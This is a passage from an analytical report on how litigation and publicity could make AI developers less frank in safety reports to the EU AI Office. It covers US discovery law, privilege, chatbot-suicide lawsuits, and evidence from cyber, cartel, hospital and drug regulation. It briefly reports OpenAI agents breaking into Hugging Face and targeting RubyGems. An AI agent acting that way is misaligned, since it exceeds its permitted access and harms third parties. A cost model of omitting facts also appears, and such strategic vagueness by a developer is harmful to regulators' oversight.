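A family that sues in Germany may still be able to get evidence through an American court. Under a federal law called section 1782, a court can order a person or company in its district to hand over documents or testify for use in a foreign proceeding.

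The leading case began when the chipmaker AMD complained to the Commission that its competitor Intel was breaking EU competition law. AMD asked the Commission to seek documents that Intel had produced in an American lawsuit. The Commission declined, so AMD applied to a court in California for them.

In *Intel v. AMD* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the district court had the power to grant AMD's request. The Commission counted as a "tribunal" because it decides competition cases, and AMD could apply because it was the complainant. The foreign proceeding didn't have to be open already, as long as it was within "reasonable contemplation". The documents also didn't have to be obtainable under European law.

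But the judge can still refuse. The Court told judges to consider:

- whether the holder of the evidence is a party to the foreign case, since the foreign tribunal can then order production itself;
- whether the foreign tribunal would welcome the help;
- whether the applicant is trying to get around foreign limits on gathering evidence;
- whether the request is too intrusive or burdensome.

The Commission had opposed AMD's request because it feared that companies would stop confessing to cartels if section 1782 made their confessions easier to obtain. European Sources Online reports that the Commission's lawyers expected similar effects in other fields where it investigates companies. When the case returned to California, the judge refused the request entirely.

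Microsoft also failed when it tried to use the law to defend itself against the European Commission. It subpoenaed documents from Novell, another software company. The Commission told the court in its *Memorandum of the Commission of the European Communities* that it didn't want this help and that the subpoena could seriously interfere with its procedures. The court quashed the subpoena in 2006.

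Section 1782 would let the German family apply for evidence while preparing a lawsuit, whereas the Product Liability Directive gives them a right to evidence only after they sue. If they plan to sue the developer, the American judge may tell them to ask the German court instead. They would have a better chance if they were suing only the developer's European representative and the American parent held the logs. Section 1782 could also apply to an evaluator in California that had tested the chatbot and wasn't a party to the case.

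A company that had complained to the AI Office about a developer would be in much the same position as AMD. It could apply for an order, but the court would probably refuse if the Commission objected.

### Legal advice shown to a regulator

American law protects confidential legal advice from discovery and separately protects material prepared for a lawsuit. Neither protection covers the underlying facts, so a developer can't make its test results privileged by emailing them to a lawyer.

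Suppose a lawyer for the invented developer writes a memo on whether the company can lawfully launch the chatbot, and the developer attaches the memo to its Model Report. Sharing legal advice with an outsider, such as the AI Office, normally ends attorney-client privilege. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a company can show advice to a regulator and still keep it from everyone else.

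In *Diversified Industries v. Meredith* (1978), a metals company had hired a law firm to investigate suspected bribery and then gave the firm's report to the Securities and Exchange Commission in response to a subpoena. The appeal court for part of the Midwest held that the company could still withhold the report from a business that was suing it. The court reasoned that companies might otherwise stop hiring outside lawyers to investigate misconduct.

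*In re Pacific Pictures* (2012) rejected that approach, as most other federal appeals courts have. A lawyer in a dispute over the rights to Superman had given stolen copies of privileged documents to federal prosecutors, hoping they would charge the thief. The prosecutors had promised not to pass the documents on to private parties unless the law or a court order required it. The court held that the privilege was lost despite that promise, and that Congress should decide whether to create an exception for people who cooperate with the government. This court covers California, where several leading developers are based.

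The ChatGPT cases in California's state courts come under state rules, which depend more on whether the company chose to disclose. In 2004 an appeal court held that the drug distributor McKesson had lost the privilege by sharing its lawyers' report with federal investigators, despite a confidentiality agreement. In 2008 another panel let energy companies keep the privilege because the government had pressured them into disclosing. A developer that shares legal advice with the AI Office is therefore more likely to lose the privilege if it does so in a voluntary briefing than in a compulsory answer. Quimbee's *In re Vitamin Antitrust Litigation* notes that the defendants similarly tried to keep the protection for litigation papers by describing their submissions to foreign governments as compelled.

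European competition law protects less legal advice than American law does. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the Court of Justice held that a company can't withhold its in-house lawyer's advice from the Commission in a competition investigation, because an employee isn't independent enough. An earlier ruling had limited protection to advice from lawyers entitled to practise in Europe. If the AI Office applied these rules, it could demand an email from a developer's general counsel in San Francisco that American law would normally protect. The developer should then object before complying, so that it could later tell an American court that it had no choice.

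The protection for in-house lawyers is limited in the United States too. In November 2025, a New York magistrate judge ordered OpenAI's in-house lawyers to share internal communications in a copyright case, according to Law360's *Authors Guild et al v. OpenAI Inc. et al*.

None of this requires a developer to hide a danger from the AI Office. The developer can report the 3% figure and keep the lawyer's opinion of it in a separate document.

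### When do the documents become public?

Winning a discovery dispute doesn't entitle the family to post the Model Report online. Parties usually agree on a "protective order", which limits the use of confidential documents to the lawsuit. The order may let the family read some documents but restrict others, such as those describing a filter's design, to their lawyers and experts. A strict protective order covers OpenAI's 20 million logs.

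The protection weakens as the case approaches a decision, because the public has a right to follow what courts do. In federal courts in California, a party needs "compelling reasons" to seal evidence filed with a motion central to the case. A trade secret can meet that test, but embarrassment or the risk of more lawsuits alone cannot. California's state courts require an overriding interest to seal such records. At trial, lawyers normally present evidence to the jury in open court.

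A judge may also quote a document in a public ruling before trial. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that a judge cited a private 2017 note by OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman when letting Elon Musk's fraud claims proceed. A developer that wants to keep a damaging sentence secret therefore has a strong reason to settle early.

### Lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots

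Character.AI and Google settled early. Megan Garcia sued them in Florida in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had been talking to a Character.AI chatbot. In an early ruling, the judge allowed product liability claims about the chatbot's design to proceed and declined to treat its output as protected speech at that stage. In such a ruling, the judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true, so it didn't establish that the chatbot caused the death.

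The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered the companies' internal safety records. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or seek to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the court papers, and the companies didn't disclose the terms.

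The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT contributed to his death, and their claims include negligence and strict product liability. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports an allegation that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. Test records and design documents could help prove or disprove this allegation.

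OpenAI denies causing the death. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Disputes Liability in Teen Suicide Case*, the company said ChatGPT had directed Raine to crisis help more than 100 times, and it also cited misuse and earlier risk factors. OpenAI filed the full conversations under seal.

In February 2026, a judge ordered that Raine's case be coordinated with others. *The National Law Review*'s "The AI Reckoning Has Arrived" (2026) counts 12 cases in that order and predicts that the claimants will ask for internal safety evaluations and records of "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It also notes that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service, which could take it outside product liability law.

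The coordinated cases still seem far from trial. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed the claimants' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). A separate federal case concerns a man who killed his mother and himself. In April, a judge refused to pause it while the state cases continue, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

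### Lawsuits that use the companies' own warnings

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly over allegedly false claims that its products were safe. Florida had sued over similar concerns in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the new complaints cite whistleblowers who said that OpenAI knew of dangers and tested too little, as well as OpenAI's own admissions about its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Iowa added a separate claim about how OpenAI tests such agents.

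OpenAI had disclosed the break-in in July, and within three months plaintiffs were using that disclosure to sue it. The states could have relied on the public account alone. But OpenAI also reported the incident to the AI Office, and Iowa would have good reason to request that report and compare the two.

In a lawsuit filed on 12 November, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the complaint cites cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own statements that their technology could one day destroy humanity. The groups reportedly rely on California's laws against unfair business practices (*OpenAI, Google, Anthropic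 Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, Claims Journal, 2026).

The court hasn't decided whether any of the five companies broke the law. A chief executive's warning about the future of AI is weak evidence that a particular model is dangerous now. As private claimants under California's unfair competition law, the groups must also show that they lost money or property. If the judge dismisses the case because they haven't shown this, the companies may never have to hand over their safety records.

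If the case survives, Model Reports could be more useful to these groups than to a bereaved family, because the reports deal mainly with large-scale dangers, the subject of this lawsuit. The groups could ask for each company's reports to the AI Office and check whether its private assessment of a model was as alarming as its chief executive's speeches.

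## Have lawsuits and publicity made firms less frank in other fields?

In a lawsuit against OpenAI, eight states have cited the company's own disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in, and a company that sees this may disclose less next time. The Commission has long predicted the same about state aid, mergers and X's risk assessment, without offering data. Nobody seems to have tested the prediction on AI developers, but there is some evidence from other fields.

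A company that fears lawsuits or bad publicity can keep quiet about a problem, report it but leave out the worst details, or stop writing things down so that there are no records to obtain. Researchers have usually measured only one of these responses at a time.

| Field | What the evidence covers | Was reporting compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber incidents | What firms write down and give to regulators | Partly |
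| Meta's research on young users | What researchers write down and study | No |
| Cartels | Whether firms come forward | No |
| Medical errors | What admitting errors costs hospitals, and how often staff report them | Varied |
| Heart surgery | What hospitals report | Yes |
| New medicines | What companies submit | Yes |

### Cyber incidents

After a serious hack, a company usually hires outside investigators to find out how the hackers got in. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give its investigators' report to customers who were suing over a 2019 data breach. The bank had argued that the report was privileged because its lawyers had commissioned it.

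*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) reports on 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators between 2020 and 2022. None of the 23 lawyers always wanted a final written report, and about half normally told investigators not to write one. One lawyer obtained written reports in about 75% of cases before the Capital One ruling and in at most 25% afterwards. An investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases.

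When investigators did write a report, lawyers edited it. One lawyer's instructions were "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator recalled spending two or three days arguing with lawyers who didn't want the report to call a server vulnerable. Lawyers were also more willing to commission a report if the company's security had been good, and some avoided one if it had been very poor, so the companies with the most to learn were the least likely to have a written account of what went wrong.

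Many of the lawyers thought investigators could give their advice orally without much loss. Investigators disagreed, because staff leave and nobody can remember thousands of network addresses from a phone call. They also said technical staff found it harder to get money for repairs without a written recommendation to show their managers.

Fear of lawsuits had less effect on security checks that companies ran before any hack. Lawyers toned down alarming assessments, and one told the assessors to leave a terrible assessment as a draft. But most interviewees thought companies kept running the checks, because preventing a hack mattered more to them than avoiding an awkward document. An AI developer's tests before launch resemble these checks, whereas its root cause analysis after an incident resembles the reports that lawyers told investigators not to write.

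What regulators received depended on their power over the company. One law firm gave them no documents and answered questions only orally. One lawyer always complied with requests from the Securities and Exchange Commission, because clients would have to deal with the agency again, but many lawyers saw little benefit in cooperating with the Federal Trade Commission. A state insurance regulator could usually get what it wanted from insurers because it could threaten their licences. Some lawyers commissioned a report to show a demanding regulator that the company had responded properly.

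Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common a practice is or what causes it. They recruited many of the lawyers through firms that insurers recommend, and those firms were especially likely to avoid written reports. They didn't interview companies' own general counsels. Lawyers also have a commercial reason to stress confidentiality, since it helps them stay in charge of the investigation. A companion paper, *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), isn't independent confirmation, because it draws on 69 expert interviews by the same team, though it adds an online workshop.

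Still, the lawyers' explanation is hard to dismiss, because many named the court rulings that had changed their advice. Woods also told The Stack, a technology news site, that the extreme version of the practice is much less common in the United Kingdom, where lawsuits over breaches matter less. Even in the United States, most cyber incidents never lead to a lawsuit, but lawyers seem to plan for the rare case that does.

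### Meta's research on young users

The allegations against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, go further because they concern the research itself. In 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, gave journalists internal research, including findings that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. States, school districts and families have since sued Meta, partly based on such research.

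The attorney general of the District of Columbia brought one of these lawsuits. In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams ruled that Meta couldn't use attorney-client privilege to keep certain documents out of the case. Williams wrote that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to "remove", "block", "button up" and "limit" their research to reduce the company's potential liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*. Privilege doesn't protect legal advice that a client uses to commit a crime or fraud, and Williams held that this exception applied.

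The judge needed only "probable cause" for this, which is a reasonable basis for suspicion and doesn't establish that Meta committed fraud. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

In January 2026 a federal judge in California took a different view, holding that the exception didn't apply to certain Meta documents about its research on young users, as Field reported in *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (2026). Business groups relied on that order when they asked the District's appeal court to overturn Williams's ruling. In July the appeal court refused because it saw no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had supported Meta. That test is very hard to meet, so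 the appeal judges didn't necessarily agree with Williams.

The judges' disagreement is about whether the privilege survives. A lawyer's advice can be privileged and still have made the research less frank.

In September 2025, current and former Meta employees alleged to the US Congress that after Haugen's leak, the company's lawyers began to screen, edit and sometimes veto research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta rejected this account and said that since 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety.

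If the allegations are true, fear of exposure affected both what researchers wrote and what they studied. But the allegations concern only Meta, and its opponents selected most of the publicly known documents. Nobody has published a count of the studies Meta ran or shelved before and after the leak. The leak also led to bad press and lawsuits, so it is difficult to tell which worried the company more.

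### Laboratory cartels

The first cartel member to confess under the EU's leniency programme pays no fine, but the cartel's customers can still sue it. Lufthansa escaped a fine by reporting an air cargo cartel, and the German railway company Deutsche Bahn then sued the airline for €1.76 billion.

*The Effects of Private Damage Claims on Cartel Activity* (Bodnar, Fremerey and colleagues, 2021) tested whether private damage claims discourage confessions. In the experiment, 192 students played sellers in groups of three. Each round, every seller set a price between 101 and 110, and the seller with the lowest price made the sale. A group formed a cartel if all three members agreed to discuss prices.

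Any member could then report the cartel. The first to report paid no fine and the second paid half. If nobody reported, the cartel still had a 15% chance of being detected in each round. Half of the students started without damages claims, which the experimenters introduced partway through. The other half started with them.

At the highest price, the fine was about 3.7 points per member. Members of an exposed cartel also had a 95% chance of having to pay damages, which came to 1.8 points each for every round the cartel had existed. Confessing therefore became more expensive the longer a cartel stayed hidden. After ten rounds at the highest price, a member that reported first would avoid the 3.7-point fine but would probably have to pay 18 points in damages.

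*Impact of Leniency Programs and Follow-on Damages on Cartel Deterrence* (Brisset and Peterlé, 2025) describes a similar experiment with 118 students in pairs. The table shows the share of cartel members that reported their cartel.

| Rule | Bodnar and colleagues, price proposals only | Bodnar and colleagues, free chat | Brisset and Peterlé, free chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No damages claims | 46% | 10% | 30% |
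| All members owe damages | 30% | 0% | 11% |
| First to report owes none, others pay | 69% | Not tested | 13% |

Reporting fell in all three comparisons when damages claims were possible, but the statistical support is weak. If claims had no effect, a drop as large as the one from 46% to 30% would occur by chance about one time in ten, and one as large as the drop from 10% to zero about one time in three. Bodnar and colleagues also compared separate groups of students, with and without claims, and found no difference in reporting. Brisset and Peterlé found a significant drop after adjusting for the round and the players' characteristics, but not in simpler tests.

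Experiments had mixed results on whether excusing the first member that reports from paying damages increases reporting. In the sessions where Bodnar and colleagues introduced this rule, reporting rose from 43% to 69%. In the French experiment it barely rose, and reporting was slightly higher, at 18%, when a fund paid the reporter's share.

The two experiments also had different results on whether damages claims prevent cartels. Bodnar and colleagues found that students formed far fewer cartels with damages claims, so the claims did some good even though the remaining cartels seemed harder to break up. In the other experiment, the share of rounds with a cartel rose from 27% to 48% with damages claims. This surprised the experimenters, who suggest that players trusted each other more when neither had much reason to report.

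These experiments measure whether firms come forward, but not how much they disclose when they do, because the players could only press a button. The players were also students with a few euros at stake, whereas a real company has lawyers, shareholders and a reputation to consider.

### Real leniency applications

Leniency applications to the European Commission fell by 60% between 2015 and 2021, according to the law firm Linklaters' *Leniency is back*. Many people blamed the fall on damages claims, because an EU directive adopted in 2014 had made it easier for cartel victims to sue.

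The Commission began a review in late 2020, in which it consulted lawyers for both companies and claimants, as well as other authorities. In the European Union's *The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes* (2023), it concluded that the prospect of damages claims appeared to be a significant deterrent. Companies worried most when nobody had discovered their cartel yet. The Commission found other possible causes too:

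- Companies weren't sure whether newer kinds of collusion qualified for leniency.
- International cartels had to apply in many countries, under different rules.
- Employees could face personal penalties in some countries.
- Companies may have thought that authorities were unlikely to catch them.

The fall extended beyond Europe, which an EU directive can't easily explain. The OECD's *The future of leniency programmes* (2023) puts it at 58% across the organisation's member countries, many of which are outside the EU, and reports the same trend in most regions. Companies may also have formed fewer cartels after a series of very large fines, which would leave fewer to confess.

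Yearly OECD figures for a larger group of countries, excluding the United States, show the timing more clearly. Calculated from the yearly changes, with 2015 set at 100, applications fell to about 67 in 2019 and 36 in 2020, when the pandemic stopped most surprise inspections. They then recovered to about 79 in 2023 and fell to 63 in 2024.

The Commission received twice as many applications in 2022 as in 2021, and three times as many as in 2020. Victims could still sue throughout the recovery, so damages claims can't fully explain the earlier fall, though they may still have reduced the number of applications. A December 2024 paper summarised in PYMNTS's *Declining Trend in Leniency* (2024) similarly argues that the causal link is far from clear.

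In January 2026 Maria Jaspers, the Commission's director for cartel enforcement, called the level of leniency applications "healthy", according to Hirst's *No-poach, information exchange, non-price collusion are on EU cartel radar, Jaspers says* (2026). Jones Day's *No Blankets Allowed* (2026) reported that Asian companies had started to apply again after several years. Jaspers considered damages claims almost a given after a Commission decision, but still opposed exempting the first company to confess from damages, because this could discourage later applicants.

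In a survey by the French competition authority, 67% of respondents favoured such an exemption if victims could recover their losses from other cartel members, according to LexBlog's *The French Competition Authority publishes its third study on the leniency procedure* (2026). The survey measured what practitioners think would help, not how many confessions the authorities are losing.

The basic weakness of all these figures is that nobody knows how many cartels exist. Confessions can fall because companies are concealing more cartels or because they are forming fewer.

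EU law already keeps a cartel member's confession itself out of damages lawsuits, so companies probably fear the consequences of confessing more than disclosure of the document. After a confession, the Commission publishes a decision that a cartel existed, and the customers sue. A Model Report doesn't normally lead to a public decision that the developer broke the law.

### Hospitals that admitted mistakes

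Hospitals used to assume that admitting an error would bring more lawsuits. But from 2001, the University of Michigan's health system investigated when a patient came to harm, told the patient what it had found, and offered an apology and compensation if the care had been poor. If it thought the care had been good, it explained why and, if necessary, defended itself in court.

Kachalia and colleagues (2010) compared claims against the health system before and after it fully introduced the programme, using records from 1995 to 2007:

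| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims a month, per 100,000 patient visits | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits a month, per 100,000 patient visits | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

Average monthly liability costs fell by about 59%. However, the study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years. The health system also insured itself and employed its doctors, so it could decide to pay without persuading an outside insurer or each doctor's own lawyer.

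The Michigan figures show what frankness cost the hospital, but not whether its staff became franker. Lambert and colleagues (2016) came closer to measuring that at the University of Illinois's hospital. After it introduced a similar programme, staff filed nearly twice as many incident reports and claims fell by half. This was also a single institution, and its programme encouraged staff to report, so we can't attribute the increase only to a change in how the hospital treated patients' claims.

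A later study of four Massachusetts hospitals did have a comparison group. Kachalia and colleagues (2018) found that trends in the rate of new claims and in legal defence costs were better at some of the hospitals than at similar ones without a programme. Most other outcomes didn't change significantly, and liability didn't get worse at any of the four. Michigan's large savings may therefore not be typical, but the study doesn't support the fear that honesty leads to many more lawsuits.

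Laws requiring disclosure have had mixed results. Pennsylvania passed a law in 2002 requiring hospitals to tell patients about serious errors. *Breaking the Silence*, a study of nurses in Saudi Arabia that reviews earlier research, reports that the number of claims per 1,000 admissions didn't change. Claims settled for much more when the hospital had disclosed the error, and settlements were largest for severe injuries. Disclosure may have strengthened those claims, or hospitals may have been more likely to disclose errors that caused the worst injuries.

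Many American states have also passed laws that keep a doctor's apology out of court. Ho and Liu found that malpractice payments were 13% lower in states with such a law, according to *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*. But McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019) found that the laws made lawsuits more likely for doctors who don't perform surgery. They suggest that some patients learned of an error only because the doctor apologised. Surgical patients are more likely to know already that something went wrong.

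### Publicity when reporting is compulsory

New York State began collecting data on heart bypass operations in 1989, and from 1990 it published hospitals' death rates, adjusted for how ill their patients had been. The newspaper Newsday then used the state's records law to get the figures for individual surgeons. Hospitals couldn't opt out, but they decided how to describe their patients, and describing them as sicker lowered the adjusted death rate.

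Green and Wintfeld (1995) found that hospitals recorded chronic lung disease in about 7% of these patients in 1989 and about 17% in 1991. Patients are unlikely to have become so much sicker in two years. Some hospitals may have exaggerated, although others may have become more careful with an unfamiliar form. Compulsory reporting ensured that the state received a report on each operation, but not that hospitals used their discretion neutrally.

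The European Medicines Agency, which won the PTC and MSD cases, offers the closest comparison to publishing Model Reports. Under a policy in force since 2015, it publishes the clinical reports companies submit to get a medicine approved, without waiting for an access request. It published the first reports in October 2016. In the first year it released about 1.3 million pages and said only 0.01% of them contained redactions for commercial confidentiality.

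Nobody seems to have compared reports from before and after the policy, so it isn't known whether companies have submitted less because of it. The agency suspended most publication in late 2018, when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam, made an exception for Covid-19 medicines in 2020, and restarted the policy more widely in 2023. Researchers could check whether reports submitted during the suspension were more detailed. But companies may not have written differently in that period, because they knew that publication would probably resume and that people could still file access requests.

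Companies have changed how they write, though. In 2016 a group of medical writers issued a guide, the CORE Reference, to help authors prepare clinical reports that would later become public. It covers topics such as protecting patients' privacy and making redaction easier. This is a sensible response to publication and is not evidence that companies leave out unfavourable results.

Drug companies would take a large risk by being less frank with regulators. EU law requires applicants to submit all relevant information, whether or not it favours the medicine, and they can't sell the medicine without approval. A detailed international guideline sets out what a clinical report should contain. Regulators can compare the report with the trial's original plan, inspect the underlying records, and delay approval until the company answers their questions.

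The agency's experience shows that a regulator can publish very large amounts of company data and still receive applications. Publicity may have made companies less candid, but not enough to stop the system from working.

### What carries over to AI developers

Developers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents, so the drop in cartel confessions is weak evidence of how they would handle an incident that clearly qualifies. The comparison is closer when it is unclear whether an incident must be reported, as with the OpenAI agents that targeted RubyGems. A cautious lawyer might then advise waiting, because a report could help claimants and the AI Office might never learn of the incident otherwise. But waiting can make a later report more expensive, as in the cartel experiments. A developer that has known about a danger for a year may have to explain why it did nothing while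 more people were harmed.

Even so, a cartel has more reason to hide than most AI developers do. Its members are knowingly breaking the law and will lose their illegal profits if they confess. An AI incident may involve no offence, and outsiders often discover it anyway.

Signatories of the Code of Practice must submit Model Reports, but they have a lot of freedom in what they write. The AI Office doesn't approve models before launch, and developers choose many of their own tests. A Model Report is therefore more like the descriptions of patients in New York, or the wording that lawyers negotiated with cyber investigators, than like a clinical report. A developer that fears lawsuits or publicity would probably submit its report on time and make no false statements, but describe a 3% failure rate as "rare" and leave out how serious the failures were.

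If the underlying records exist, the AI Office can correct that kind of report by asking for the tests and fining the developer for an incomplete answer. If nobody wrote anything down, the Office may have no document to demand and no obvious sign that the answer is incomplete. The developer's engineers also lose the information, so a missing record harms safety more than an unreported one.

Of the three items in the invented Model Report, (c), the advice of two employees to delay the launch, would be most at risk, because the company has no everyday use for it. The company needs test results like (a) to improve its chatbot, much as companies kept checking their security before a hack, and it needs (b), the description of the filter, to maintain that filter. But a lawyer could ask the two employees to raise their concerns in person next time, and the product would work just as well.

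The cyber lawyers were mainly worried about the company's own documents turning up in court, so a promise to keep the AI Office's copy secret wouldn't change that advice. Record-keeping duties like those in the Code help more, but it is far easier to require a company to record particular tests than to make an employee put a doubt in an email.

Developers may also find it harder than hospitals to benefit from honesty. Michigan's health system knew which patient it had harmed and could offer that person an explanation and money. A developer that finds a fault in a chatbot with millions of users may not know who was affected, and an early admission could alert every potential claimant at once. When a family comes forward, the developer can still follow part of Michigan's approach by investigating quickly and offering compensation before a lawsuit.

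The AI Office will be able to collect better evidence than any of these comparisons. It receives successive Model Reports from the same companies, so it could check whether the reports describe fewer failures, or describe them more vaguely, after a court first orders a developer to hand one over. It would also have to ask for the internal records behind a sample of the reports, since a shorter list of failures could mean that the models had improved.

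## Do AI developers have more to fear from litigants than from regulators?

Some of the American cyber lawyers who avoided written reports for fear of lawsuits still gave regulators what they asked for, because their clients would have to deal with those regulators again. An AI developer's lawyers also risk both lawsuits and trouble with regulators. If they worry more about lawsuits, Model Reports may stay vague even though the AI Office can fine developers that mislead it.

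### Why litigants might deter more

A developer has many more potential litigants than regulators. The EU has one AI Office, but people harmed by a chatbot, consumer bodies and investors may all be able to sue. Public authorities can sue too, and eight American states are suing OpenAI. A developer that persuades one judge to protect a Model Report has to persuade the judge in the next case as well.

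But many injured people never sue, and in Europe they need a plausible claim before a court will order disclosure. The AI Office can ask questions even when nobody has been hurt. It has also opened a complaint tool to the public, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), so people who might sue can also take their evidence to the regulator. The Office's main weakness is its size. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the most advanced models as small, and cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

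Litigants also can't promise leniency. If a developer admits a fault to one family and settles, the next family can still sue. The AI Office can reward frankness, because the Commission can accept a developer's offer to fix a risk and close the matter. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission must also take such commitments into account when it sets a fine. But the Commission can't protect the developer from anyone else.

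The AI Act caps fines, but damages may have no upper limit. The Product Liability Directive forbids caps on compensation, and American juries can add punitive damages. In October 2026 Anthropic told investors that a catastrophe might cause losses that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" could cover (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

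Still, damages depend on somebody suffering a loss. A near miss may lead to no claims, but the AI Office can fine a developer for a misleading answer about it. The AI Office can also restrict a model or take it off the market, which can cost the developer far more than the maximum fine.

A government can do worse to a developer than fine it, as Anthropic's dispute with the US government shows. Anthropic would not let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, and in February President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using them. The Department of War then designated the company a national security risk. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors of "significant reputational harm" however the court cases end. The dispute has nothing to do with safety reports, and the AI Office has no such powers.

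The same fault can lead to claims in several countries, and a report that becomes public in one can be used as evidence in another. The Commission's decisions also have effects across borders, since it calculates the maximum fine from worldwide turnover and can take a model off the market in all 27 EU countries with one decision.

Finally, a frank sentence can be used against a developer for years. Suppose the invented developer writes in 2027 that it considers the remaining risk to vulnerable users acceptable. A lawyer could read that sentence to a jury in 2033, after a user has died. The AI Office's staff are more likely to read it alongside the test results and to know that every launch leaves some risk. But they can also compare it with what the developer tells them later, and if the two conflict, the developer may have to explain which was misleading.

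### What does a report add?

Together, these arguments make a fairly good case that litigants can cost a developer more in total than regulators can. They don't show that the developer should leave anything out of a Model Report, because that depends on how much a particular passage would add to what the developer might lose anyway.

If a court can already order disclosure of the test logs, omitting the 3% figure from the report does little to protect the developer. The report would add the company's explanation of the figure and any admission that goes with it. The family's lawyers could also use the report to work out which logs to ask for.

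A developer that cared only about money would compare two amounts:

- **Added cost of reporting** = number of claimants × increase in each claimant's chance of winning × average damages
- **Expected penalty for omission** = chance that the AI Office discovers the omission and imposes a fine × size of the fine

All the figures in this example are invented except the 3% ceiling on fines. A developer has a turnover of €20 billion, so the maximum fine is €600 million. A fault in its chatbot has harmed 1,000 people who might sue, and damages would average €500,000 per successful claim. With the logs alone, each claimant has a 20% chance of winning. If the Model Report also describes the fault frankly, the chance rises to 22%.

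The developer's total expected damages are €100 million without the passage and €110 million with it, so reporting adds €10 million. Suppose the AI Office has a 10% chance of discovering the omission, and would then impose a fine of €150 million, a quarter of the maximum. The expected penalty for omitting the passage is €15 million. Reporting is therefore cheaper, even though the developer's expected damages are about seven times the expected penalty.

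With these figures, the developer breaks even if the report raises each claimant's chance of winning by three percentage points. The result is quite fragile:

| Change to the example | Added cost of reporting | Expected penalty for omission | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €10 million | €15 million | Report |
| The logs are missing, so the report raises the chance of winning from 10% to 20% | €50 million | €15 million | Omit |
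| Average damages are €5 million | €100 million | €15 million | Omit |
| The report becomes public and prompts 500 more people to sue | €65 million | €15 million | Omit |
| The AI Office has only a 2% chance of discovering the omission | €10 million | €3 million | Omit |
| The AI Office would impose the maximum fine | €10 million | €60 million | Report |

The row with higher damages probably matters most for American developers. If each claimant could win €5 million, a report that raised their chances of winning by more than 0.3 points would cost the developer more than it saved. A developer could face low damages in Germany and high ones in California for the same fault. Since it sends the AI Office only one report, it may write that report with the higher damages in mind.

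The possibility of losing access to the EU market can change the answer again. If a quarter of the developer's turnover comes from the EU, a three-month withdrawal would cost it €1.25 billion in revenue, about twice the maximum fine, though less in profit. If the AI Office had an even chance of ordering such a withdrawal after discovering an omission, reporting would become cheaper in three of the four rows where omission is now cheaper. Omission would still be cheaper in the row with €5 million damages.

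This assumes that a frank report wouldn't lead to a withdrawal by itself. If the fault is bad enough, the report might, and the developer would then have a reason to hide the fault from the regulator even if it had nothing to fear from litigants.

The same average loss can also arise in different ways. A two-point increase in each claimant's chance of winning could mean that the report slightly helps everyone, or that it has a one in 50 chance of deciding all 1,000 cases at once, at a cost of €500 million. The average loss is €10 million either way, but managers who fear a ruinous loss would worry much more about the second possibility.

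The maximum fine is higher for the largest developers. Christoph puts it at more than €9 billion for Alphabet. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A full year at that rate would put its maximum fine at about $2 billion, though the Commission would use revenue from the previous financial year, when a fast-growing company earned less. Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, so even the maximum fine wouldn't threaten its survival.

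### Facts, opinions, dissent and tests

A developer might sensibly report one item and omit another, because the added cost of reporting and the expected penalty for omitting vary with the kind of information.

Reporting **facts that the developer has to report** adds the least litigation risk. The 3% figure comes from logs that the AI Office can demand and a court can order the developer to produce. An omission is also relatively easy to prove, since anyone who obtains the logs can compare them with the report. Fear of litigants is a poor reason to leave such a fact out, unless the developer expects that nobody will check. That fear may still affect the wording, since writing "rare" gives claimants less to quote than "3%" and carries a smaller risk of a fine than leaving the fact out.

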